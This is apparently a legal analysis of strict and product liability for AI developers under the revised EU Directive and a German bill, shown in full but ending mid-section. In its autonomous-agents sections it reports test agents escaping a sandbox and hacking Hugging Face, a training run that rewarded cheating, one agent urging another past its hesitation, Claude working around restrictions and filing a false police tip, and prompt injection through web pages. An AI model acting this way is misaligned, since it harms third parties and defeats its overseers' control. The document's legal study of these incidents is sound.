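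Kahn (2026) warns of two side effects of strict liability in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. It could discourage developers from releasing open-source models, which others can download and change. It could also push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The second effect would help alignment, because a developer that runs a legal or accounting service with its own model is in the same position as a software maker that operates its own robotaxis.

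## The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The revised Directive is the first EU law to make AI developers liable for harm without proof of fault. The European Parliament and Council adopted it in October 2024. Member states must turn it into national law, with little freedom to add or remove anything. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) is the German bill to do this, and it would replace the Product Liability Act of 1989. The bill follows the Directive closely, and its explanatory notes explain how a claim would work.

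### AI models as products

Under the Directive, software is a product however the maker supplies it, including on a device, through the cloud or by subscription. The German government left "software" undefined so that the law can cover future technology, but the Directive's explanatory recitals name AI systems as an example. A free chatbot is also a product if a company offers it as part of its business.

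The Directive also covers products that a company puts into service in the EU without selling them first, such as a lift that its manufacturer installs. This rule might apply to a developer that uses an unreleased agent for work in its European offices, but it probably would not apply to a test in a Californian laboratory.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for anyone to use, change and pass on is not liable under the Directive, but a company that builds the same model into a robot vacuum cleaner is liable for the model's defects. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its other services. The government's notes treat software as commercial if users pay for it or provide personal data that the supplier uses for more than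 improving security or compatibility, and people who download a free model anonymously do neither.

The exclusion of information causes more difficulty because it may cover advice from chatbots. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a column in the Austrian newspaper Krone that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of a few minutes, and a reader who did so injured her skin. The court held that the newspaper was not liable under the old directive, because the advice was not a product. In *Gutachtliche Stellungnahme*, a written opinion for the Bundestag's legal affairs committee, the Berlin law professor Wagner (2026) applies the same reasoning to chatbots, so a developer would not be liable under product liability law if its chatbot gave grossly wrong medical advice and the user fell ill. Wagner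 thinks this is right, because a test for defects is a poor way to weigh freedom of information against other basic rights.

At a Bundestag hearing on 13 April, Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna who helped develop the Directive, asked that the German law define software more broadly, to include all digital content and digital services (*Wortprotokoll der 31*, 2026). She argued that only this would ensure liability for the serious health damage that online games and social networks can cause. A claimant could also argue that the defect lies in the software that composed the advice, because AI systems are products.

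Much of the harm from misaligned models could come from what they tell people. A model that has learned to flatter, for example, might encourage a patient to stop taking their medicine. If Wagner is right, the Directive gives developers no reason to stop a chatbot from misleading its users, although it does give them a reason to stop an agent from deleting files.

### Defendants and claimants

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, commissions it or sells it under their own name. A travel agency that puts its brand on a rented chatbot is therefore a manufacturer. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's maker and the product's maker are both liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. An AI developer will often be the component maker. It can escape liability if the defect came from the design of the finished product or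 from the instructions that the product's maker gave it.

A customer who retrains a model can also become its manufacturer. This happens if the customer substantially changes the model without the developer's consent, creates a new or greater danger, and then supplies the model to others or puts it into service. A developer that agreed to the change remains liable. Developers that sell retraining as a service may therefore have a reason to check what customers teach the models.

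When a developer is based outside the EU, as many leading ones are, its EU representative and the importer are liable alongside it. If neither exists, the injured person may be able to sue a warehousing and shipping company, a supplier that fails to name someone further up the supply chain within a month, or in some cases an online platform.

*Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (Kulaga, Methmann and colleagues, 2026) contains the written views of the experts at the hearing. Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry expects consumers to sue the small German firm that built foreign software into its product. That firm would then have to pursue the software's maker abroad. If the firm decided that doing so was not worth the cost, the foreign developer would pay nothing, although the law makes it fully liable.

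Only natural persons, not companies, have a claim. They do not need to have bought or used the product, so a stranger whose photographs an AI agent deleted can sue. Claims can also pass to others, such as heirs or a health insurer that has paid for treatment. The developer therefore does not save money just because its victims were insured.

### Which losses count

The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, so a laptop used for both work and family matters qualifies. Loss or corruption of data is covered only if the data are not used for work at all. Damage to the defective product itself is excluded.

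Germany's old Act made people bear the first €500 of property damage and capped a manufacturer's liability for injuries from the same defect at €85m. The new rules remove both limits. If a household robot caused €100 of damage in each of a million homes, its maker would have owed nothing under the old Act and would now owe €100m.

The Directive protects the stranger's photographs even though they are stored on someone else's server, but the stranger may still receive very little. Under the German bill, the stranger can claim the cost of restoring the data, even without having it restored. If restoration is impossible, compensation depends on whether the data had economic value, which family photographs rarely have. German law does not compensate for their sentimental value. A developer might therefore owe €300 if a technician can recover the photographs, but nothing if they are permanently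 lost. Wagner expects most claims over private data to be small.

The Directive does not cover pure economic loss, such as savings that an AI agent sends to the wrong account. It also does not cover privacy violations or discrimination by themselves.

Wagner calls the exclusion of business property outdated. If a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a private car can claim but the owner of a delivery van cannot. He doubts that EU law allows Germany to close this gap, but Martin Schmidt-Kessel, a consumer law professor in Bayreuth, told the hearing that it does. Wagner does support excluding business data, because covering them would expose manufacturers to very large risks that are hard to assess.

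These exclusions reduce s, the share of the loss that the law compensates. The table uses invented figures to divide the €100m harm from the earlier example in two ways.

| Loss | Covered? | Household robots | Office agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury and recognised psychological harm | Yes | €55m | €1m |
| Private property | Yes | €30m | €1m |
| Cost of restoring private data | Yes | €0m | €8m |
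| Business property and business data | No | €10m | €40m |
| Pure economic loss | No | €5m | €45m |
| Private data lost for good, with no economic value | No | €0m | €5m |
| **Share compensated (s)** | | **85%** | **10%** |

In the earlier example, €2m of alignment work pays for itself only if the developer bears more than half of the harm. For the household robots, q × w, the chance of a successful claim times the share of the award paid, must exceed 59%. For the office agents, the developer bears only a tenth of the harm even if every claim succeeds and it pays in full, so it would spend at most €0.4m to prevent €4m of harm.

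The true share will vary by product, but it is likely to be low for agents that work mainly for companies, because the agents' mistakes mostly affect business data and money. Companies can still sue for negligence or breach of contract, which adds to the developer's expected liability, but a negligence claim requires proof of fault and a contract may limit what the developer owes.

### When a misaligned action shows a defect

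Courts apply an objective standard to decide what safety people are entitled to expect, and they consider all the circumstances. Several factors listed in the Directive are relevant to alignment.

A warning can lower the level of safety people are entitled to expect, but the German government notes that a product with a warning can still be defective. Developers therefore cannot rely on warnings instead of investing in alignment.

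Courts also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes understandable mistakes such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. A user who approves an agent's fiftieth request of the day without reading it makes a similar mistake. A court could well find a model defective if it is safe only when users are perfectly attentive.

The Directive also mentions a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the government's notes, a design that allows a product to develop unexpected or dangerous behaviour counts against the product. This fits a robot that adapts to its owner's home, but it fits a model less well if the developer fixes its parameters before release, because any unwanted goal is then already present. For such a model, the claimant would have to rely on the general test.

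If a developer breaks a binding safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred, one provision of the Directive treats the product as defective, while another only presumes that it is. Wagner and Wendehorst both criticise this contradiction and advise Germany to let the Court of Justice resolve it. A developer who obeys the rules can still be liable for a defective product unless the law required the feature that made it defective.

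Even with these factors, it is hard to say whether one harmful action proves a defect. The agent that deleted the photographs may have completed a million other tasks without trouble. A court could judge that action alone by asking whether anyone should have to expect it. The developer would then pay for almost any harmful act that a sensible person would have avoided. This is close to Teubner's proposal to judge software like a human assistant, except that the developer would pay instead of the operator.

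A court could also look at the model's overall record. If the model makes fewer harmful mistakes than its rivals or than human workers, it may be safe enough, and the victims of its remaining mistakes would receive nothing. The Directive's wording allows both approaches. It refers to the safety of the product, which favours looking at the overall record. But people may also reasonably expect that a stranger's software will never delete their files, which favours the other approach.

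As under negligence law, the claimant will usually have to show a defect in the model's design, not a manufacturing defect in a single copy. But all copies of a model are normally identical, so once one claimant has shown that the model is defective, others can point to the same defect. In 2015, the Court of Justice allowed a similar inference for pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, holding that a device could count as defective because others in its series were, given how much safety patients may expect.

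### Comparison with a safer design

Under the old Act, German courts usually compared a design with safer ones available at a reasonable cost, as in the airbag case. The revised Directive neither requires nor forbids this comparison. Under the German bill, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or comes onto the market later. Wagner adds that a product is not defective for lacking safety technology that was unavailable at the relevant time.

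This brings back much of negligence law. Suppose a rival of the developer in the €100m example has spent €2m on alignment and reduced the risk of harm from 10% to 6%. A court can find the developer's model defective by comparison if the developer has spent nothing. By also spending €2m, the developer matches the rival and may owe nothing for the remaining 6% risk. It then has no reason to spend more, even if further research would be worth the cost to society. Product liability would give it little more reason to look for new methods than negligence does.

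Comparing products still has one advantage over a negligence case, because the court can look at how the models behave instead of judging the developer's research. If alignment research makes a model delete the wrong files half as often, a test can show the difference even if no expert can explain why the research worked. The research can therefore protect the developer from liability even if a court would have missed its value in a negligence case.

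This works best for frequent mistakes. If one model causes a disaster once in a hundred million tasks and another once in a billion, no ordinary test will reveal the difference. The court would then have to consider the developer's methods after all, or decide whether anyone should have released a model with such a risk. As with negligence, the incentive is weakest for rare, severe failures.

### Responsibility for updates

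Under the old rules, a manufacturer was responsible mainly for defects that existed when it put the product on the market. The revised Directive extends this responsibility for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. Control includes being able to supply software updates, directly or through someone else. If the manufacturer still has control when the harm occurs, the court applies the safety standards at that time.

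A developer that hosts its own model always has this control. If researchers publish in 2028 a reliable way to prevent a certain kind of misbehaviour, a court could then expect a model released in 2027 to include it. The developer is liable for defects caused by an update or by the lack of a necessary safety update, although the Directive does not itself oblige anyone to supply updates.

Bundestag records show that the experts disagreed about how heavy this burden is. Schmidt-Kessel told the hearing that if an AI system develops in a way that endangers people or property, the manufacturer must correct it for as long as it has control. Felix Methmann, of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, said the rule gives companies a clear incentive to take safety seriously throughout a product's life. Kulaga objected in his written statement that manufacturers face permanent responsibility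 for software and AI, and that this is especially costly for small firms that depend on other companies' components. His proposed amendments are included in Kulaga and colleagues.

The rule clearly benefits alignment because the developer cannot ignore a problem that emerges after release, and the expected savings from better methods last for years. But the developer can choose how to respond, as with the duty to monitor products under negligence law. If a filter brings the product up to the expected level of safety, the Directive gives the developer no further reason to correct the model's goals.

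The rule could also discourage developers from keeping control of their models. A company that lets people download a model cannot force them to install a safer version, and it could argue that the model left its control when it was downloaded. A court might disagree because the company can still publish updates. A user who ignores those updates may receive less compensation. But if the company's argument succeeds, its liability depends only on the standards of the release date, even though the dangerous version is still in use.

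Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial change to the product starts a new period. The government's notes apply the same principles to changes made by updates or continuous learning, so a frequently retrained model could give rise to liability for much longer than ten years.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

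The development-risk defence protects a manufacturer that proves the objective state of science and technology at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What the manufacturer's own staff knew is irrelevant. In 1997, the Court of Justice held that even the most advanced knowledge counts, as long as it was accessible.

This defence matters more for AI than for most products because developers cannot fully predict what their models will do. Its effect depends on how precisely a court describes the defect. If the court says the defect is that the model sometimes pursues the wrong goal, the defence fails, because researchers have known about that problem for years. If the court says the defect is that the model deletes other people's files when a server is nearly full, the defence could succeed, because perhaps no existing test would have revealed it. The airbag ruling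 supports the broader description, because BMW's knowledge of the general risk was enough to defeat the defence.

Wagner considers the defence very narrow. He knows of no manufacturer that has used it successfully in Germany in 40 years. One reason is that the Bundesgerichtshof does not allow it for manufacturing defects, as it held in a 1995 case about an exploding mineral water bottle. Another is that a court must first find the product defective by the standards of the relevant time, and a product will seldom be defective by those standards if nobody could have discovered the danger. Wagner therefore supports keeping the defence.

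Methmann was less confident, telling the hearing that some consumers would go uncompensated because a manufacturer successfully relied on the defence. He suggested collective compensation schemes to help them. Like the social insurance Zech proposes, such a scheme would encourage alignment work only if riskier developers paid more into it.

Wagner's evidence is reassuring for ordinary products but applies less to AI. Defects in AI models are almost always design defects, for which the defence is available, and undiscoverable behaviour is more likely in a trained model than in a bottle. The German government keeps a rule that denies the defence to makers of approved genetically modified products, on the grounds that genetic engineering can cause harm that nobody could foresee during development. The same can be said of AI. Wagner sees no reason to extend the exception to other products, and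 thinks that if Germany abolished the defence, it should do so for every manufacturer.

The rule on updates limits the defence for hosted models. Once the first incidents are public, the developer can no longer claim that the defect was undiscoverable, and it must act. The defence is then mainly useful for the first unexpected incidents. If a model's dangerous behaviour first appears in a disaster, the defence may still remove liability for the most serious failures.

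The defence can also discourage research into unknown dangers. A developer that publishes a new way to detect hidden goals makes it harder for itself and its competitors to argue that such goals were undiscoverable. A developer that cares only about liability might therefore prefer not to look, but it cannot stop university researchers and rival companies from publishing such methods. Without the defence, developers could not escape liability by showing that a danger was undiscoverable, so they would have a stronger reason to look for it.

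### National differences and the start date

Member states may keep existing exceptions to the development-risk defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence for any product, Spain excluded it for food and medicines, and France excluded it for products derived from the human body. Germany excludes it for genetic engineering and, as the German insurers' association GDV (2026) notes, has a separate and equally strict law on medicines. Most other states allow the defence for all products.

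These differences will hardly change a developer's budget. Fewer than 2% of the EU's population live in Finland and Luxembourg, so liability there adds little to the expected costs of a company that sells across Europe. A large state could have more influence. The Directive lets states abolish the defence for particular kinds of products if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. Germany, for example, could abolish it for the most capable AI models, but its bill does not. Even then, the victim would have to prove a defect, so this would not be danger-based liability.

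Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, reported that the Bundestag would vote on the German bill on 8 October 2026, following the legal affairs committee's recommendation. Under the bill, the new Act replaces the old one on 9 December, but products on the market by 8 December remain under the old Act. An AI model released in November 2026 would therefore fall under the old Act at first, but a later update that substantially changes it could make it a new product.

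The German bill also requires appeal courts to publish their final product liability judgments online. The government estimates that around 2,000 cases a year will reach the state appeal courts, and most of these cases won't involve AI. But developers will be able to see which failures courts treat as defects, much as they can learn from negligence judgments.

Some member states, including Austria, are late in adopting laws to implement the Directive. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a victim in such a state cannot rely on it directly against a developer. Courts must interpret their existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Until the new law is in force, an Austrian who sues over a defective AI model may first have to argue that software is a product.

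## Harm done by autonomous agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed test environment and broke into the hosting company Hugging Face. No employee had told them to. Alignment work is meant to prevent this kind of harm, but the revised Directive would not have given Hugging Face a claim even if it had already applied.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got onto the internet while looking for the test's answers, and then entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had left some of its usual safeguards off to find out how capable the agents were (OpenAI, 2026). The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July.

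Hugging Face lost mainly confidentiality and working time. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and brought in outside specialists. It found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. Forlini adds that the agents ran destructive commands on the cloud systems only as simulations. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services.

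OpenAI had early warnings. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after agents had overloaded an internal service. It closed some gaps and resumed testing, but the people in charge did not know how significant the May event was. An alert on 19 July started a new investigation, and the next day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI made the link when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had obtained and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

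Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked the company for $100m and a public record of what the agents had done, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law, and it asks for an injunction but no damages. LASST needs an injury of its own to have a claim, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group relies on dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident.

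California's attorney general followed on 16 November with a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make it give up profits from the practices in question, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

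Neither lawsuit would compensate Hugging Face. LASST's founder attributes the company's inaction to "structural reasons", which he did not specify. One plausible reason is that the two companies work together. After the attack, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a restricted programme for cyber defenders. If victims prefer cooperation to litigation, the developer can expect to pay almost nothing for such harm under any liability rule.

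### Who would pay Hugging Face

Suppose the same thing happens in 2027 to a company with servers in Germany, and this company does sue. German law applies, and the revised Directive is in force.

Under fault-based law, the company could probably prove that OpenAI was careless. Anyone who creates a danger must take reasonable precautions to protect others, and this duty covers laboratory tests as well as products on sale. OpenAI tested agents with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards, and restarted the tests after agents had misbehaved. An expert could name the missing precautions, such as better isolation and a monitor that could stop the test. The law professor Ryan Calo points out in AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) that future defendants will also find it harder to call a break-out unforeseeable.

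The company would have more trouble recovering its loss. If agents alter data on its own machines, it can claim the repair cost as property damage under section 823(1). That is less certain if it rents the machines, and copying information doesn't damage property. German courts also protect an established business against direct interference, but only where other rules leave a gap and after weighing both sides' interests. Section 823(2) could help because breaking into protected data is a crime in Germany, but the crime requires intent, and no OpenAI employee intended the break-in. LASST has a similar difficulty with the Californian offence, which requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly". It argues that employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

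The revised Directive has two gaps here. It covers only products that a manufacturer has sold, supplied or put into service, and OpenAI never released the prototype. It also gives claims only to natural persons, and Hugging Face is a company. Lawmakers would have to close both gaps before Hugging Face could claim for harm done by the prototype. Kim van Sparrentak's proposal for an AI liability act might extend the Directive to testing, but that alone would not let companies sue. GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved in the attack, did go on sale in July, but as a company Hugging Face still could not claim under the Directive.

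A German danger-based statute could be modelled on the car keeper's liability. Whoever runs an AI agent at their own expense and decides how to use it would have to pay for the injuries and property damage it causes. OpenAI clearly ran the agents, so the harmed company would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. But the harmed company would recover little more than under section 823(1), because its loss consists mostly of copied data and working time. The statute would also have to cover testing, as the Genetic Engineering Act does, and financial loss, as the Water Resources Act does. With both additions, OpenAI would owe the clean-up costs even if it had contained its agents as well as anyone could.

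In this case, replacing fault-based liability with danger-based liability changes less than widening the range of compensable losses would. The choice between fault and danger would matter more in a future incident where a developer with an excellent test environment still lost control of an agent.

Danger-based liability also affects which precautions developers choose. A court looking for carelessness would notice the weak isolation first. But OpenAI traced part of the cause to a training run that contributed to the prototype, in which agents were rewarded for cheating and did it increasingly often. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Now that OpenAI has published these findings, a court could ask whether another developer had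 rewarded cheating or set impossible tasks without giving its agents a way to stop. Danger-based liability would give developers a reason to look for other such causes before anyone has published them.

### Four other cases

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Fortune* reported the same month, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, that one model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report the incident.

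The tip was marked as spam, so the only harm was the loss of a few minutes of an officer's time. German fault law gives no damages for that, and the revised Directive gives a police force no claim. If police had arrested someone because of the tip, that person might have a claim against a careless developer under section 823(1), which protects freedom. The Directive does not cover the loss of liberty itself, only a medically recognised psychological injury that resulted from it. A developer therefore pays a great deal in the rare case where an incident causes serious harm, but nothing for harmless incidents that warn of it. Liability is supposed to work this way, but it gives developers a reason to care about harmless incidents only if they see them as a forecast of expensive ones.

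Financial loss is a more ordinary problem. Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to pay its clients' invoices, and the agent sends €40,000 of a client's money to the wrong account. The client can sue the firm for breach of contract, and German contract law presumes the firm was at fault unless it proves otherwise. The client has no contract with the developer, and neither section 823(1) nor the Directive covers pure economic loss. The developer therefore pays only what the firm can recover under the contract between them. If that contract limits damages to a year's fees of €6,000, the developer bears 15% of the loss and the firm bears the rest. German courts strike down some such limits in standard terms, even between businesses, so the developer's share could be higher.

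The Directive works much better when an agent injures a consumer. Suppose a kitchen robot running on a hosted model is told to clear the stove and tips hot oil over its owner. If the model is defective, the owner can claim full compensation from the robot's maker or the model's developer. A danger-based statute modelled on the car keeper's liability would give the owner nothing, because the owner is the robot's keeper, and would make the owner pay if the oil hit a guest instead. For household products, such a statute would shift the cost towards the person who knows least about alignment, unless legislators named the developer as the liable party.

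The last case is an agent that nobody admits to running. Its model has open weights, meaning anyone can download the model and run it on a rented server. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines an agent that has copied itself to such a server and controls its own money. Nobody has documented such an agent yet. Lopez points out that California knew whom to sue over Hugging Face because the agents belonged to OpenAI, and that there is no such defendant when an agent has no owner.

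A victim could still sue the company that published the model. Under fault-based law, they would have to show that publishing it was careless. Under the Directive, they would have to be a private person with a covered loss, and the company would have to have supplied a defective model commercially. With no keeper, a danger-based statute would hold nobody liable unless it made the developer liable instead. Such liability would give developers a strong reason to hesitate before publishing weights. The milder option is a fund like the one German motor insurers finance for people injured by unidentified drivers. Contributions would have to depend on risk, as with Zech's social insurance.

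An agent that escapes from its developer's own computers differs from one that a stranger downloads, because the developer would arguably remain the escaped agent's keeper, just as a dog's owner does when the dog runs away.

| Case | German fault law | Revised Directive | Danger-based statute modelled on the car keeper's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI probably careless, but much of the loss may not count | Nobody: unreleased model, company as victim | OpenAI, but only for property damage unless the statute adds lost money; must cover tests |
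| Claude sends false or unwanted submissions to websites | Nobody, unless a protected interest suffers | Nobody: public bodies cannot claim | Nobody, unless the statute adds lost money |
| Accounting agent loses a client's money | The firm, under its contract; the developer only through its own contract with the firm | Nobody: pure economic loss | Nobody, unless the statute adds lost money; then the firm |
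| Kitchen robot injures its owner | The robot's maker or the developer, if careless | The robot's maker and the developer, if the model is defective | Nobody, because the owner is the keeper |
| Open-weight agent with no identifiable operator | The developer, if publishing the model was careless | The developer, if it supplied the model commercially, the model is defective and the victim is a private person with a covered loss | Nobody, unless the statute makes the developer liable or creates a fund |

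The developer is directly liable without proof of fault for few of the harms that autonomous agents cause, and the largest gap in liability is for financial loss. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

### Employees, animals and machines

OpenAI both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Usually one party develops an agent and another deploys it, as the accounting firm did. Courts and legislators then have to divide liability between the developer and the deployer, and how they do so depends partly on whether they think of the agent as an employee, an animal or a machine.

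Weil favours comparing the agents to employees. If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, he wrote in an opinion piece quoted by AFP, OpenAI would be liable. American law makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. OpenAI might answer that the agents had gone beyond their job. KQED notes that they had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. This defence would be weak because the agents were still trying to complete the assigned test, and the law usually treats an employee who uses forbidden methods to finish a task as acting in the course of their work.

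If the deployer is the employer, however, the developer is more like the college where the employee trained, which is not liable for its graduates' mistakes. The American rule would therefore put strong pressure on the accounting firm and affect the developer only through the firm's purchasing decisions. Section 831 of the German Civil Code would put less pressure on the firm, which could defend itself by showing that it chose a well-tested model. That would at least help developers that can document their safety tests.

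AI agents are unpredictable, like animals, but German law holds an animal's keeper liable, not its breeder. If the same rules applied to agents, the exception for working animals would let a company avoid liability for its accounting agent by proving that it took care, while a family would be liable for its household agent regardless. This would be odd, because companies are likely to give their agents access to far more money and data.

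The developer has a prominent role only when autonomous agents are compared with machines. As with driverless shuttles, the deployer would be the first to face liability, but the victim or the deployer's insurer could claim against the developer by proving a defect.

None of these comparisons matches how control over an agent is divided. The developer shapes what the agent tries to do, while the deployer chooses its tasks, its permissions and how often a person checks its work. Suppose a type of office agent causes €10m of harm a year. The developer could prevent €4m of it by spending €2m on alignment, and the deployers could prevent another €3m by spending €1m on tighter permissions. Both measures are worth taking because each costs less than the harm it prevents.

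If the deployers pay for all harm, they tighten permissions, but the developer does the alignment work only if its customers will pay more for a safer agent. If the developer pays for all harm, it does the alignment work, but the deployers have no reason to restrict their agents unless the developer makes them. With an equal split, the deployers still tighten permissions, because spending €1m saves them €1.5m. The developer would spend €2m on alignment to save €2m, so it gains nothing. Both parties have a reason to act only if the developer's share is between one half and two thirds.

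No court could find that range in a real case. A more practical rule would let the victim claim the full amount from either party, then divide the loss so that the developer bears harm caused by training and the deployer bears harm caused by careless permissions. That gives each party a reason to fix what it controls, but someone has to find out what went wrong, and the evidence may be inside the developer's systems. Bargaining could also correct a poor division, as in Tsoy's model, but only if deployers can tell safer agents from riskier ones.

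A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST relies on this law against OpenAI. The law does not create liability without fault, so a careful developer can still defend itself on other grounds. In October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a bill that would go further for hacking by making the companies behind AI agents liable when the agents break into other people's systems.

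### Instructions and attacks by others

A developer may object that it should not pay for harm that someone else initiated, such as a user who instructed the agent or a criminal who manipulated it. German law accepts this argument in some cases. In 1972, the Bundesgerichtshof decided a case in which impatient motorists had driven around a road accident that blocked the street, damaging the pavement and the grass verge. The court held that the driver who caused the accident did not have to pay for the damage to the verge, because the motorists had made their own free decision.

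The objection is weak when the instruction was harmless. A user who asks an agent to free up storage has not decided to delete a stranger's photographs. The agent chose that method, and its training influenced the choice. The user may share the blame for giving the agent access to the stranger's files, but that is a reason to divide the cost between user and developer rather than release the developer from liability.

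The argument against holding the developer liable is much stronger when the user intended the harm. A fraudster who orders an agent to empty bank accounts has made a free decision. But the developer can still be liable if it had a duty to guard against such users. The Road Traffic Act has a similar rule: a keeper whose carelessness lets a thief take the car remains liable for the accident that follows. A developer with poor safeguards is in much the same position. It would probably respond to this liability with filters, identity checks and better security, although training the model to refuse such orders would help too.

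Attacks on the agent itself are more relevant to alignment. Suppose a criminal hides an instruction in a web page, and the accounting agent reads it and obeys. The criminal acted deliberately, but a well-trained agent would have ignored the instruction. Under the revised Directive, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. A danger-based statute would probably lead to the same result, since cyberattacks are too common to count as force majeure. Under fault-based law, however, the developer owes nothing if its protection against such attacks met the required standard.

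If a third party's manipulation of an agent broke the causal link, developers would have less reason to train their agents to resist it, and agents need this training. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated during the Hugging Face attack because it recognised that running code there was unauthorised. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. That instruction came from OpenAI's own system, so the company could hardly have blamed a third party for it.

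The objection to holding the developer liable is strongest when the user has changed the agent. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to ignore its safety training has created a new danger that the original developer cannot undo. But the developer could have made the model harder to retrain or kept the weights private, so a court might still ask whether publishing them was careless.

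## Proving causation

The cases in the previous section assumed that everyone knows what the agent did. In court, the victim has to prove it. Under strict liability, victims don't have to show that anyone was careless, but they must still show who or what caused the harm. In German courts, the judge must have no reasonable doubt about this, so a claimant whose account is 70% likely to be true normally loses.

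### Four questions about a burst pipe

Suppose a family goes skiing in January and leaves an AI agent in charge of the heating. A small German firm sells the agent and sends each task to whichever of two large developers' models is cheaper at that moment. Before leaving, the father tells the agent to save energy. On the third night the heating stops, the pipes freeze and burst, and the water does €40,000 of damage.

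The family has to show that the agent switched the heating off. A fault in the thermostat or boiler would have had the same result. Agents often act through other people's accounts, so the thermostat's record may show only that someone used the family's login. Developers can also lose track of what their agents have done. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until a week after the attack ended.

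The family can sue the firm without knowing whose model was involved, because the maker of a finished product is liable for its defective components. But the model's developer will bear the cost only if someone can establish which model, and which version of it, handled the task that night. A car can be traced to its keeper by its number plate, but an AI agent can be traced only if the companies involved keep records.

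Even then, the family must show that the defect caused the harm, which means showing that an agent without the defect would have left the heating on. In ordinary software, an expert might find the faulty line of code, but a trained model has no such line. Running the same task again may produce a different answer, and the developer may have replaced the model before the trial. A danger-based statute would make causation easier to prove. A neighbour whose cellar floods, for example, would have to show that the agent's unpredictable behaviour caused the harm, but not how a safer agent would have behaved.

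Finally, the firm will point out that the father told the agent to save energy. As with the deleted photographs, a harmless instruction should not defeat the claim, so the parties are more likely to dispute the facts, such as whether he approved a complete shutdown. A record of his exchange with the agent could settle this, and the firm holds that record.

### Access to the developer's evidence

Article 9 of the European Union's revised Directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The Bundestag passed the German version in October 2026, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

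Before a court can order disclosure, claimants must have sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. In its notes on the bill, the German government says a coherent account is usually enough if specific indications make it somewhat probable. The family could produce its meter readings, a message from the app and a technician's report on the thermostat. The court could then order the firm to disclose its command logs, similar complaints from other customers and its test results for frosty weather.

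The Directive's recitals, in the text from the Council of the EU, extend disclosure to documents that the defendant must create by compiling or sorting material it already has. Courts can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. A developer might therefore have to turn its logs into a readable timeline instead of handing over millions of lines of raw data.

However, the duty applies only between the parties to the lawsuit. Wagner points out that claimants cannot use it against outsiders, such as the safety authorities to which manufacturers report problems. If the family sues only the firm, it cannot use Article 9 to see the model developer's logs. The firm can also ask for the family's evidence, such as its messages to the agent.

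### When the court presumes a defect or a causal link

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but allows shortcuts:

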